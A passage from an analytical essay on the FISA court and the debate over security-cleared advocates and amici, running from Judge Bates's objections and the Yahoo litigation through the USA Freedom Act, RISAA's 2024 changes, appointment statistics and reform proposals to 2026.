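Bates also thought a full-time advocate would slow the court down. The judge on duty routinely handled forty or more applications a week. Eight of the eleven judges lived outside the Washington area, and most of them could not easily read classified filings at home. An advocate would need time to read each draft, decide whether to take part and write a response, so the government would have to file more than the usual seven days ahead. The facts might change in the meantime, and the judge would have to keep both sides informed. Cases would run past the judge's week on duty.

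Roger Vinson, another former FISA judge, disagreed and did not expect a heavier caseload to overwhelm the court, according to Ballotpedia's *Obama announces changes for FISA court*. The caseload has also fallen a long way since Bates wrote his comments, which give 2,068 applications for 2012, or about forty a week. There were 352 in 2024, or about seven a week.

Not every case is urgent, and FISA already has an emergency procedure for those that are. The court renewed its phone-records orders for seven years, which left ample time to argue about the word "relevant". *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (Chin, 2021) proposes a permanent adversary, and its proposal includes audits of applications that the court has already approved. These audits would not delay surveillance.

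Bates's argument was stronger for disputes of fact. An advocate would have no client and, for security reasons, could not interview the target or the target's associates. With only the FBI's file, an advocate could point out gaps in the evidence that Anna K. works for a foreign navy, but a staff lawyer could do that too. The advocate would not need to talk to Anna K. to argue about what "customer" means in a statute.

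He also doubted that an advocate would do much for public trust. He thought greater transparency and a public debate about the rules would help more than "a new layer of secret bureaucracy". That put him close to the critics who want the law published, although he warned that an opinion with the crucial facts blacked out could mislead readers, and that a summary could be worse.

Bates wrote that an outside advocate appointed at the court's discretion was "likely to be helpful". He asked Congress not to limit such appointments to novel legal questions, because a judge might also want help with unfamiliar technology. But he opposed letting an advocate choose which cases to enter, and said judges were "fully capable" of recognising the cases that needed one.

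That is the least convincing part of his argument, because a judge who has heard only the government may not realise that a legal question is open to dispute. As Walton pointed out, FISA had no procedure in 2006 that would have let Judge Howard invite an outside view, but nothing in Howard's order on the phone records suggests that he wanted an outside view.

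## The case for a security-cleared advocate

Bates would have let judges call in an outside lawyer occasionally. Two other former FISA judges had asked for more in the summer of 2013. James Robertson, who served on the court from 2002 to 2005, and James Carr, who served from 2002 to 2008, accepted that its work had to stay secret. But they wanted someone with a security clearance to argue against the government when a case raised a hard question.

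Robertson spoke at a workshop of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in July. He thought approval without an opposing side "works just fine" for individual warrants, as Common Dreams' *What You Need to Know About the FISA Court* (2014) quotes him, but he objected to it for whole programmes. Abramson (2013) reported his view that Section 702 had turned the court into "something like an administrative agency" that approves rules for others to follow, which he did not consider a judge's work. "I submit that this process needs an adversary," he said, according to The Hill's *Former judge calls for FISA court improvements*, and he suggested that the Board itself might take that role. He had left the court before it approved the phone-records programme or saw a Section 702 certification, so he was judging both from outside.

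Carr's proposal was smaller. When an application raised a new constitutional or statutory question, the judge could choose an already cleared lawyer to challenge the application. Carr (2013), in *Prepared Remarks of James G. Carr*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this would happen only "once in a very great while". He proposed it because he and his colleagues had several times faced questions none of them had met before. The staff lawyers' help was not always enough, he wrote in a *New York Times* article quoted in MPR News' *Judge would add critical voice to secret courts* (2014). He did not distrust the government, which he called an "honest broker" that told the court when something was new, as The World's *Former FISA judge offers solution to restore confidence in court* (2013) reports.

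### What an opponent is supposed to add

Robertson told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) that judges often react to one side's brief with "hmm, that sounds right, until we read the other side". This can happen even when the first brief is honest, because a competent argument for one reading of a statute usually sounds right by itself, and a judge who finds it convincing has little reason to look for a better one.

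In 2006 Judge Howard heard from nobody whose job was to argue against the government. An opponent could have told him that the government's reading of "relevant" relied on cases about subpoenas much narrower than the phone-records programme, and that Section 215 required the records to be relevant to a particular investigation. The Second Circuit accepted much the same argument in 2015.

An opponent also puts pressure on the judge to give reasons, because the judge has to explain why one side loses. Howard's order explained very little. But some judges give reasons without an opponent. In 2004 the government first asked the FISA court to approve bulk collection of data about who was communicating with whom online. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government filed a long legal memorandum and the court wrote a long opinion, though nobody opposed the request.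 Without an opponent, then, the public's chance of ever reading full reasons depends on which judge gets the case.

An advocate who lost could also appeal to the Court of Review. As Carr pointed out, nobody appeals when the government wins unopposed. The losing brief would stay in the file, where the next judge asked to renew the order could read it.

Someone inside the court could do some of this work. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, suggested that judges could assign one of the court's own legal advisers to write a brief against the government. This would cost little, and the adviser would already have a clearance. But the adviser would afterward go back to giving the same judges neutral advice, and could not appeal.

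### Yahoo's challenge

By January 2014 the FISA court had only once heard a private party contest a surveillance directive on its merits. That case began in 2007, when the government used a stopgap law passed that August to direct Yahoo to help it intercept, without individual warrants, the communications of customers the government believed were abroad. Yahoo refused, and the government asked the court to compel it.

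While Yahoo's case was under way, the government amended the certifications behind the directives it had sent the company. In February 2008 Judge Walton ordered another round of written arguments, on questions including whether the statute allowed such an amendment and whether the government could still rely on the earlier directives, as emptywheel's *The Shell Game the Government Played During Protect America Act Challenge* (2016) describes. In an ordinary application, only the government would have answered these questions.

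Walton ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, which became public in 2014, he agreed that Yahoo could raise its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. But he held that the directives were reasonable and fell within a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. The court refused to suspend his order during the appeal, so Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo's general counsel later said the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, PBS reported.

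The Court of Review upheld the ruling that August, in its second decision ever. It held that Yahoo easily had the right to bring the challenge, according to Georgetown Law's *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B*. On the merits, it compared foreign intelligence to the "special needs" cases, in which courts let the government act without a warrant because its purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. The targets were foreign powers or their agents, whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad. The judges also thought that the government had enough safeguards and that Yahoo had shown no actual harm.

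Yahoo had little means of showing any. Its lawyers had security clearances and asked for a copy of a classified appendix redacted to their clearance level, but the government did not have to provide one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review also listed among the safeguards a set of classified procedures that Yahoo had not received.

So Yahoo's challenge produced most of the benefits expected in theory, including a detailed opinion and an appeal, but Yahoo still lost. One defeat is weak evidence against having an opponent, since the government may have had the better argument. The case is stronger evidence that an opponent needs to see the file. It also suggests why other companies seldom tried, because Yahoo had to risk heavy fines to defend rights that mostly belonged to its customers.

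### Who calls the advocate in

In December 2013 the President's Review Group, a five-member panel President Obama appointed after the Snowden leak, recommended a permanent Public Interest Advocate to represent people whose privacy or civil liberties were at stake. A judge could invite the advocate into a case, but the advocate would also receive docket information about applications and could intervene uninvited. The group reasoned that a judge "might not always appreciate the importance of an adversary proceeding in advance".

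The group worried that the advocate would have too little to do, since few applications raise hard questions. It suggested that she work on the staff of a strengthened Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, as Robertson had more or less proposed, or that the government hire a law firm or public interest group long enough for its lawyers to get to know the agencies. The group advised against a rotating panel of outside lawyers, who might know too little about classified programmes.

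A month later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended a panel of private-sector lawyers called Special Advocates. The FISA court's presiding judge would choose the panel, and the judge in each case would decide whether to call on a member. Special Advocates would speak for privacy and civil liberties in general, unlike their British and Canadian namesakes, who speak for one excluded person. They could oppose an application, suggest changes or conclude that it was lawful. The campaign group Access Now also preferred lawyers from outside government, because government lawyers hoping for promotion might be open to "capture".

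The two proposals disagree most about whether judges can spot the cases that need an opponent. The Board thought they could, based on what former FISA judges told it, but it still suggested a precaution. The court's rules already required the government to file a memorandum when an application raised a new legal or technical issue, and the court could respond by asking a Special Advocate for a preliminary view on whether the case needed an advocate. The Board also wanted judges to consider calling an advocate for renewals if nobody had fully examined the issue the first time, as was true of the phone-records orders from 2006 onwards. This approach would probably catch many of the cases that worried the Review Group, though it still relies on the government to recognise when its own argument is new.

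Even a lawyer with a security clearance isn't entitled to see any particular document. Yahoo's lawyers learned this, as did lawyers in 2013 for five internet companies that wanted to publish how many surveillance orders they received. Some of those lawyers had clearances, but they could not see everything the Justice Department had filed. The Board therefore wanted a Special Advocate to see all the government's filings in any case she joined.

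| | Standing public advocate | Special advocate on a panel | Amicus called by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers participation | The judge or the advocate | The judge, perhaps after an advocate's preliminary view | The judge |
| Whom the lawyer represents | People whose privacy or civil liberties are at stake | Privacy and civil liberties interests generally | Nobody; the amicus advises the court |
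| What the lawyer may see | Docket information, with access to full files left open | All government filings in the case | Whatever the judge or a statute allows |
| Whether the lawyer can appeal | Yes in many proposals, though the Review Group did not say | By petition, or by asking the judge to refer the case | No |

Carr's plan doesn't match any one column. The judge would invite the lawyer, as with an amicus, but the lawyer would oppose the government, and Carr expected appeals to follow. Even under this plan, no lawyer would probably have opposed the 2006 phone-records order, because Howard would have had to think of inviting one.

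### Whether an opponent makes secret law more respectable

People who wanted the law published objected to the idea of a security-cleared advocate. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said the court was making secret interpretations of the law and that "no judge, and no court, should play that role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret surveillance court overhaul urged* (2013). Christopher Sprigman, a law professor, added that Congress had to decide in public whether to put everyone under surveillance. On their view, having two lawyers argue over a secret interpretation doesn't make it more legitimate. It might even make the interpretation harder to get rid of, since officials could say it had survived a challenge.

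Some of what the advocates' supporters wrote gives reason for this worry. Carr predicted that appeals would calm public concern "whether or not the opinion of the Court of Review became public", and the Board also gave public confidence as one of its reasons. After Yahoo lost, the government used the decision to press other companies to comply, according to a *Washington Post* report that The Intercept (2014) cites. A ruling against a determined opponent was presumably more useful for this than an uncontested one.

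Supporters replied that Congress should provide both an advocate and more publication. The President's Review Group wanted the court's opinions released promptly, with redactions where needed, unless secrecy was essential to a properly classified programme. The Board thought a Special Advocate could tell the court when briefs from other outsiders would help, and ask it to give public notice that they could file them. With both reforms in place, an advocate would matter most in cases where publication had to be delayed.

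Yahoo's case also gives the supporters some backing. The Court of Review published a redacted opinion in January 2009, less than five months after its decision, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*. By comparison, the public waited seven years to learn how the FISA court read Section 215. But Yahoo's name was blacked out of the published opinion, and many of the other papers stayed sealed until Yahoo went back to court in 2013 to get them released. Yahoo kept pushing until 2016 because it had customers to reassure and a reputation to protect. An appointed advocate would have neither, so the supporters' reply depends on Congress requiring publication.

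### An advocate with no injured client

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". Someone who asks for a court order must normally have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that was caused by the conduct they complain of and that the court can put right. A lawyer whom Congress appoints to defend everyone's privacy has no such injury. The Congressional Research Service's March 2014 report *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* gives this as a reason to doubt that a public advocate could appeal an order or ask a judge to reconsider it. Congress could not solve the problem just by giving the advocate those rights in a statute.

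One possible answer is that standing doesn't matter here. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to do some work that is only incidental to deciding disputes, such as approving search warrants. If FISA orders are similar, the usual rules about parties might not apply. But an ordinary search can turn into a real dispute once the target learns of it, and FISA surveillance almost never does. Carr used this difference to explain why FISA cases needed an opponent and ordinary warrants did not. The difference therefore supports having an advocate but weakens one argument for letting her appeal.

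Another answer is for the advocate to rely on someone else's standing. A person without standing can file briefs and argue alongside a party who has it, but cannot ask the court for relief that no such party is seeking. An advocate could have supported Yahoo this way. But in most FISA cases the government is the only party.

*The Constitutionality of a Public Advocate* (2014) argues that two doctrines together would give an advocate standing in every matter the FISA court hears. Third-party standing lets someone assert the rights of people who face an obstacle to asserting their own, and surveillance targets who don't know they are targets seem to qualify. The second doctrine relies on the government's own interests. The Congressional Research Service doubted both arguments. It thought that under the first doctrine the advocate would probably still need an injury of her own, and that under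 the second she would be a government official litigating against the government, which Article III generally forbids. A permanent advocate with that much independence would probably also need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed two ways for a Special Advocate to seek review of a FISA judge's decision. The advocate could petition the Court of Review, which would be free to refuse, or ask the judge to refer the decision to that court. Surveillance would normally continue in the meantime. The Board said that both routes avoided the doubt about standing. This is more plausible for a referral, which a judge makes, than for a petition, which looks much like an ordinary appeal.

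An amicus raises far fewer difficulties because she seeks no relief of her own. Courts may hear from outsiders whenever they find it useful. In December 2013 the FISA court let the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group, file a brief arguing that Section 215 did not allow bulk collection. But the court refused the group's requests to reconsider an earlier order and to make the government argue its case publicly, saying that an amicus had no standing to make those requests.

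### How Congress settled on an amicus

Members of Congress had proposed stronger versions. *Let the Sun Shine on Surveillance Court Judges*, by Representative Adam Schiff, explains the bill he announced in 2013 for an independent "public interest advocate" from outside the government. By early 2014 President Obama favoured having the court appoint private lawyers for particular cases, without a permanent office. The federal judiciary's opposition to a permanent adversary and the doubts about standing were both reasons for a weaker version.

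The House passed a version of the USA Freedom Act in May 2014 that relied on amici. *Fixing what ails the FISA* (Carr, 2014) called the reforms "less than needed". A committee of the Constitution Project, a bipartisan legal group, wanted the Senate to create an advocate with a specific mandate to represent the public's privacy, according to Benton's *The Constitution Project Calls for Strong Public Representative at Terror Court*. That November, a stronger Senate bill with special advocates fell short of the sixty votes it needed to proceed.

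The approaching expiry of Section 215 then gave both sides a reason to compromise. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 created a pool of cleared amici for the court to appoint, but gave them no client and no right to appeal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had recommended guaranteeing them a part in all the proceedings in a case and access to all the government's filings, but its *Assessment Report* noted that the Act guaranteed neither. The court named its first panel of five that November. When Yahoo released the last batch of documents from its case in 2016, it welcomed the addition of a "special advocate" to the FISA court, though the new amici had fewer powers than the Board had wanted special advocates to have.

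## When the court must appoint an amicus, and how often it has

The USA Freedom Act gave the FISA court a pool of security-cleared amici, but because the court's cases are secret, they can argue only when a judge appoints them. So before asking how well amici argue, we should ask how often judges appoint them, and whether they do so in the cases that raise the hardest legal questions.

### The pool, and the duty to use it

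The presiding judges of the FISA court and the Court of Review jointly choose the pool of amici. Under the U.S. Code, they must designate at least five people with expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. They can take suggestions from anyone, including members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and no outside body has to approve their choices. The executive branch has some indirect influence, because everyone in the pool must be eligible to see classified information.

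The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, and two lawyers in private practice, Amy Jeffress and Marc Zwillinger, have been on the list since November 2015. David Kris, the former Justice Department official, joined in 2016. Four members are technologists, the kind of experts Bates had wanted judges to be able to consult. The newest members, law firm partners Jennifer Daskal and Stuart Nash, joined in February 2026.

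A judge must appoint someone from the pool when an application, in the court's opinion, "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge issues a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". The amicus provisions do not define any of these words. In all other cases the judge may appoint any person or organisation that seems useful, or let an outsider file a brief.

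Suppose the government asks a judge to rule that a shipping firm's "customers" include everyone who has ever received a parcel. If she thinks this reading is new, she must either appoint an amicus or find that appointing one is not appropriate. But the government's lawyers will probably present it as an ordinary application of older cases. If she agrees, the duty does not arise, and she does not have to record that she considered whether it applied.

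The judiciary reports the number of findings each year and sends Congress their text, although the U.S. Code bars it from posting the text online. A judge who sees nothing new in an application leaves no such record. This is a serious gap because the phone-records programme could easily have been approved without one. A judge who accepted the government's subpoena cases in 2006 might also have concluded that its reading of "relevant" wasn't novel. It would have been harder to conclude that the reading wasn't significant, since the order covered nearly everyone's calls.

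### How a question reaches a higher court

An amicus who loses cannot appeal, but the FISA judge can send a question of law to the Court of Review after ruling. The statute says the judge "shall certify" such a question, but only if the judge decides it deserves review, either to keep the court's rulings consistent or in the interests of justice. The Court of Review can then send back binding instructions or decide the whole case itself. It can also certify a question to the Supreme Court, which may appoint an amicus from the same pool or from outside it.

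Judges have used this route. In February 2016 Thomas Hogan, then the FISA court's presiding judge, certified a question, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) appointed Zwillinger to argue it. Two years later the Court of Review accepted a question on whether the ACLU and two other groups had standing to seek access to the FISA court's opinions. It appointed Donohue, although the groups were there to argue for themselves.

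Sills (2017) argued that certification is constitutional and would ease concerns about the lack of appeals. Certification avoids the standing problem only because the judge requests the review, so a judge who has just ruled for the government must want the ruling checked. Some judges evidently do, but a judge who feels sure of her answer, perhaps because only one side argued, has little reason to request a review.

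### What Congress changed in 2024

Before 2024, a judge reviewing a yearly Section 702 certification had to appoint an amicus only if something in it looked novel or significant. In 2023 the court ruled on three certifications and modified the orders in all three, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, but it appointed no amicus that year. The changes show that the judges scrutinized the certifications, but they heard only from the government before approving surveillance of hundreds of thousands of targets.

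The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which Congress passed in April 2024 to renew Section 702 for two years, reversed the default. A judge must now appoint someone from the pool to help review any Section 702 certification or set of procedures, including amendments, unless she has already appointed an amicus under the older provisions. She can decline only if she finds that an appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay. She can no longer skip the amicus for a certification just because she sees nothing new in it.

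If the court appoints an amicus, Congress also requires it to rule within sixty days of receiving the certification or making the appointment, whichever deadline comes first. The court can take longer only if a judge finds that extraordinary circumstances require it and that national security allows it. Sixty days is tight for an amicus new to a programme in which several agencies each have their own procedures, but less so for the pool's longer-serving members.

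RISAA made two other changes, and critics of the court dislike both. One limits every amicus to "the specific issues identified by the court", even in cases unrelated to Section 702. Goitein told the Senate in January 2026 that this limit "defeats the very purpose" of having amici, since much of their value comes from raising points the judge has not considered.

There are some reasons for the limit. A judge with sixty days to rule may not want an amicus to reopen questions that the court settled years ago, and judges in ordinary courts usually expect amici to keep to the issues in the case. A judge can also word the issue broadly. If she asks whether the procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, an amicus can argue about almost anything that matters.

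But Goitein seems right about this change. Judges could already ignore an amicus's irrelevant arguments or limit the length of briefs, as the Court of Review did in 2018 when it capped them at thirty pages. The new limit matters mainly when a judge asks the wrong question. If Judge Walton had appointed an amicus under today's rule for his 2008 opinion on the phone-records programme, the amicus could have argued about the privacy statute but not that the records weren't "relevant", the argument that eventually won.

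A more recent example shows how narrow the court's questions can be. While reviewing the 2025 certifications, the court was separately considering a new certification on drug trafficking. According to ODNI, the court appointed amici to assess how the government's legal interpretations in the drug certification would affect the way it carried out the procedures in the others. The question was sensible, and an outsider might not have known to ask it. But an amicus who noticed an unrelated fault in the procedures would have had to get the court to add it to her assignment.

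The other disputed change requires a judge who appoints an amicus under the new presumption to choose, "to the maximum extent practicable", someone with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection. Goitein objects that most people with both kinds of expertise used to work for the government and may share its outlook. The court already hears the government's view, and Congress created the amici to supply a different one.

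Her worry is reasonable, but former officials can be useful opponents. As the President's Review Group feared, a privacy lawyer who has never seen how an agency chooses its targets may miss the weakest part of the government's account. Jack Goldsmith, Goitein's own example of someone who caught bad secret law, was a government lawyer when he withdrew the torture memos.

The preference is also narrower than her criticism suggests. It covers only appointments under the presumption, which applies only if the judge has not already used one of the older provisions. A judge who thinks a certification raises a novel question can choose any member of the pool. After ten years of eligibility for these cases, a professor such as Donohue might well count as an expert in intelligence collection. The preference may still influence whom the presiding judges add to the pool, but the limit on issues looks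 like the more damaging change.

### What the presumption covers now that Section 702 has lapsed

Congress set an expiry date for Section 702 but not for the amicus provisions, which are in a different part of FISA. So the duty to appoint an amicus for a novel or significant question still applies to individual surveillance orders and the court's other work. The presumption also remains law, but it applies only when the government submits something for review under Section 702.

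That could still happen for a few months. On 17 March 2026, about three months before the lapse, the court approved another year of collection, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court can keep administering the procedures it has approved while that order lasts. Companies must still hand over communications in the meantime, McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

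The court reportedly told the government in March to rebuild the filters that analysts used to find Americans' communications. If the government submits revised procedures, a judge would probably have to appoint an amicus or explain why not. It is less clear whether the government can submit amendments under a provision that Congress has let lapse. The Justice Department was also reportedly appealing the ruling. An appeal would go to the Court of Review, which has its own duty to appoint an amicus for novel or significant questions.

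In late October the March opinion was still secret, 44 days after the legal deadline for releasing it or a summary, according to a letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff. So the public could not read what any amicus had argued in the most recent certification review, or how the court had responded. Unless Congress renews Section 702, there will be no certification reviews for the presumption to apply to after 17 March 2027.

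### Ten years of appointments

The judiciary publishes its amicus figures in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The table covers the reporting years from 2015 to 2025 except 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, so its columns do not add up to totals for the whole period.

| Year | Applications | Appointments | Individuals appointed | Findings that an appointment was not appropriate |
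|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 1,010 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,010 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 456 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 2022 | 358 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 363 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 352 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The matching totals for 2015 and 2019 are a coincidence. The applications column excludes Section 702 certifications in most years because the government usually classified their number. The 2023 total includes that year's three certifications.

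The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts classed all four appointments in 2015 as discretionary. Judges found a mandatory appointment inappropriate in five cases that year, but in three of them the judge appointed an amicus anyway under the discretionary power. Those appointed included Kenneth Cuccinelli, together with the organisation FreedomWorks. The court had no pool of amici before 25 November, and the findings probably had more to do with this than with any reluctance to hear from outsiders.

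The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded one amicus appointment in 2016, the Court of Review's appointment of Zwillinger in the case that Hogan had certified. The FISA court therefore appointed nobody that year, when it received 1,752 applications.

Dividing appointments by applications gives a misleading picture of how appointments have changed. The rate rose about 35-fold, from about 0.06% in 2016 to about 2% in 2024, but applications fell by about four-fifths over those years, so it would have risen fivefold even if the courts had still made only one appointment. The numerator also includes appointments for Section 702 certifications, while the denominator mostly excludes the certifications themselves.

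A low appointment rate would not show much anyway. Of the 352 applications in 2024, 308 asked for electronic surveillance, a physical search or both, and most requests of this kind depend on facts about the target. Robertson and Carr both thought that judges could handle them without anyone arguing the other side. Appointing an amicus in all 308 would have greatly raised the rate but might have changed very little. A court that appointed an amicus in only one case a year would have a good record if no other case raised a new legal question.

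In the appointments column, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately, and counts the same person twice if both courts appoint her in one case. Two amici appointed by both courts in a single case would add four to the total, so the seven appointments in 2024 could represent only a few cases.

The figures also don't show that RISAA's presumption worked. Appointments rose from none in 2023 to seven in 2024, the year Congress created the presumption, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had already recorded seven in 2021. No judge used either of the presumption's exceptions in 2024.

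The court appoints the same few people repeatedly. Jeffress and Zwillinger each received appointments in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and both had also served in the first two years. Repeat appointments give amici the experience that the President's Review Group wanted an advocate to have. They also mean that the judges whose thinking an amicus is supposed to challenge decide whether to appoint her again. There is no evidence in the figures that judges avoid awkward amici, but they could do so without breaking any rule.

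The number of appointments doesn't capture the full effect of having amici. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described two cases in 2019 in which the court told the government that it was considering an amicus for a novel or significant question. The government then dropped one application and changed the other so that the question no longer arose. The prospect of an opponent may have led officials to abandon a weak legal theory or save it for a better case. There were no such cases from 2021 through 2024.

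The findings column is the most misleading, because it could suggest that judges almost never turn down an amicus when the law calls for one. After 2015 it contains a single finding, from 2022, when the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also recorded four appointments. But a judge who considers an application routine doesn't have to make a finding, so the column can't show how often judges missed a question that an outsider would have spotted.

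A better test is to look for the novel questions first and then check whether an amicus argued them. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) tried this for the first five years, using the decisions the government had declassified. It called the record "mixed at best" and found several cases without an amicus that seemed to raise obviously novel or significant issues. This is the strongest evidence that judges' own sense of novelty is too narrow, although an important question is easier to recognise after reading the opinion about it. The method also depends on having an opinion to read, so it would probably have missed a case like Howard's 2006 order, which gave almost no reasons.

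### Taking the choice away from the judge

Most proposals since 2020 are meant to make appointments depend less on what the judge notices. Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, offered the best known of them as an amendment to a surveillance bill. The Senate adopted the amendment by 77 votes to 19 on 13 May 2020, but Congress never passed the bill.

The amendment sought to bring amici into the most significant cases, including those involving public officials, political candidates, religious or political organisations, or the media. This trigger is easier to apply than novelty, because a judge can see from the application whether the target is a newspaper. It would probably have covered the Carter Page applications, where the problem was missing facts rather than a new legal question. The amendment would also have given amici more access to the government's material,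 including evidence in the target's favour. Without that access, an amicus in Page's case might have been as poorly informed as the judges were.

The list of sensitive targets alone would not have covered the phone-records programme, which did not target particular people. In such cases, the judge would still have to recognise that a question was significant. The amendment's other main reform might help more, since it would let an amicus petition the FISA court to certify a question for appeal. The Congressional Research Service warned that similar provisions in a 2023 draft bill could raise constitutional problems because an amicus lacks standing. The risk seems smaller if the judge can still refuse the petition.

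After Leahy left the Senate, supporters revived the proposal in 2024 as the Lee-Welch amendment, but Congress enacted RISAA's narrower amicus provisions instead. In January 2026, Goitein urged the Senate to adopt Lee-Welch, keep the presumption for certifications, and repeal both the limit on issues and the preference for dual expertise. This combination would do more than the other options to bring an amicus into important cases without wasting her time on routine ones.

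Bills from 2026 would let congressional leaders propose amici or would require an amicus in every case. Leaders can already suggest names, since the presiding judges may consider recommendations from any source. RISAA also lets certain leaders and their staff attend the court's proceedings. A formal power to propose amici would make the pool depend less on the judges' preferences. It might not make the pool more critical of the government, because leaders of both parties often support the surveillance programmes.

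Requiring an amicus in every case would eliminate the judge's discretion. But the pool has ten members, and only about six are lawyers. With 352 applications a year, each lawyer would handle nearly sixty, on top of a full-time job. Congress could enlarge the pool, but amici who spent most of their time on routine applications might start treating every application as routine. The court's designated attorneys, who already review the applications that target US persons, seem better suited to handling the routine ones.

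By late November 2026 Congress had enacted none of these changes and was still debating whether to renew Section 702. The House voted 235–191 in April to renew it until 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which describes new controls on FBI searches but no changes to the amicus rules. The Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up the bill, and the House then rejected a short extension the day before Section 702 lapsed.

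Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said in November that a renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Negotiators were under pressure to add it to the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups opposed this, mainly because they wanted an open debate and votes on reform, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Senators who want stronger amici have a similar reason to object, since they would probably lose their chance to offer amendments.

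## What happened in the cases where an amicus argued

We can't tell from the number of appointments whether amici change decisions, because a judge who appoints an amicus is free to disagree with her. An amicus can affect a case in several ways, even without winning it. The court might refuse the government's request, or approve it with a condition, such as a report to the judge. A higher court might take up the legal question. Or the government might get everything it asked for, and the only difference is that the judge has had to answer the other side in writing. Enough is public about four surveillance disputes since 2015 to sort them by these outcomes.

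### FBI searches for evidence of ordinary crimes

In August 2015, while reviewing that year's Section 702 certifications, Judge Thomas Hogan asked Amy Jeffress about the FBI's searches of the data. Foreign targets write to Americans, and the agencies kept both sides of the exchange. FBI rules let agents search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant to find evidence of any crime, even one unrelated to national security. Hogan had to decide whether the rules satisfied the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

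The government's view was roughly that it had already collected the messages lawfully, so looking through them was not a new search. FISA also expressly lets agencies keep and share evidence of a crime.

Jeffress generally agreed that the agencies were choosing foreign targets properly, as the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported, and she found no fault with how the NSA and CIA searched for Americans. But she argued that the FBI's rules "go far beyond the purpose for which the Section 702-acquired information is collected". According to emptywheel's *Former Top Holder Aide Says Back Door Searches Violate Fourth Amendment*, she devoted at least ten pages to this argument and wrote that the government could not use FISA to investigate "wholly unrelated ordinary crimes". She wanted the court to judge each search separately under the Fourth Amendment. Jeffress had been a senior aide to Attorney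 General Eric Holder, so she is a counterexample to the worry that former officials will share the government's outlook.

Hogan approved the FBI's rules on 6 November. He assessed the programme as a whole rather than treating each search as a separate event. He thought it would be odd to let the FBI keep evidence of a crime but forbid agents to look for it. He also considered the risk to Americans remote, because the FBI had told him that searches in ordinary criminal cases almost never brought up Section 702 material. But he required the FBI to tell the court whenever an agent looking for evidence of an ordinary crime found and read an American's information in the Section 702 data.

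This changed little in practice. emptywheel's *How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform* calls the changes minimal and criticizes Hogan for not considering FBI "assessments", an early stage of inquiry at which agents don't yet need specific facts suggesting a crime. The condition also depended on the FBI noticing and reporting its own searches. In January 2018 Congress went further and required agents to get a court order before reading the results in some criminal investigations. Goitein told the Senate that the FBI never complied in the six years the requirement was in force. In 2024 RISAA banned most searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime.

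Congress eventually adopted much of what Jeffress had wanted, though there is no evidence that her brief prompted it. Hogan's opinion quoted little of the brief, and officials published the opinion without it. The public could not read the brief until 2017.

Her constitutional argument also did better in ordinary courts. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that searching Section 702 data for a person in the United States needs its own Fourth Amendment analysis. According to the ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order*, a trial judge then held that the FBI's searches in that case had violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors keep the evidence on other grounds. These rulings suggest that Hogan rejected a serious argument, though they don't prove him wrong. The defendant in the later case could appeal when he lost, whereas Jeffress had no right to appeal Hogan's decision.

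### Digits dialled after a call connects

A pen register is a device that records the numbers someone dials but not the conversation. FISA judges can approve one on much less evidence than a wiretap requires. The difficulty in 2016 was that people keep pressing keys after a call connects.

Suppose Anna K., the invented shipping clerk, calls a calling-card service and, once connected, dials her contact's number abroad. The FBI wants that number. If she then calls her bank and enters her PIN once connected, those digits are content. Under the statute, what a pen register records "shall not include the contents of any communication". The equipment could not distinguish a PIN from a phone number, so the legal question was whether a judge could let the government collect all the digits but forbid it to use the ones that were content.

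The U.S. government relied on a neighbouring provision that requires it to use "reasonably available" technology to avoid recording content. It argued that Congress would hardly have written this requirement if a pen register could never pick up any content. The government's *Reply Brief* (2016) therefore read the ban as covering deliberate collection of content but not "incidental, unavoidable" collection.

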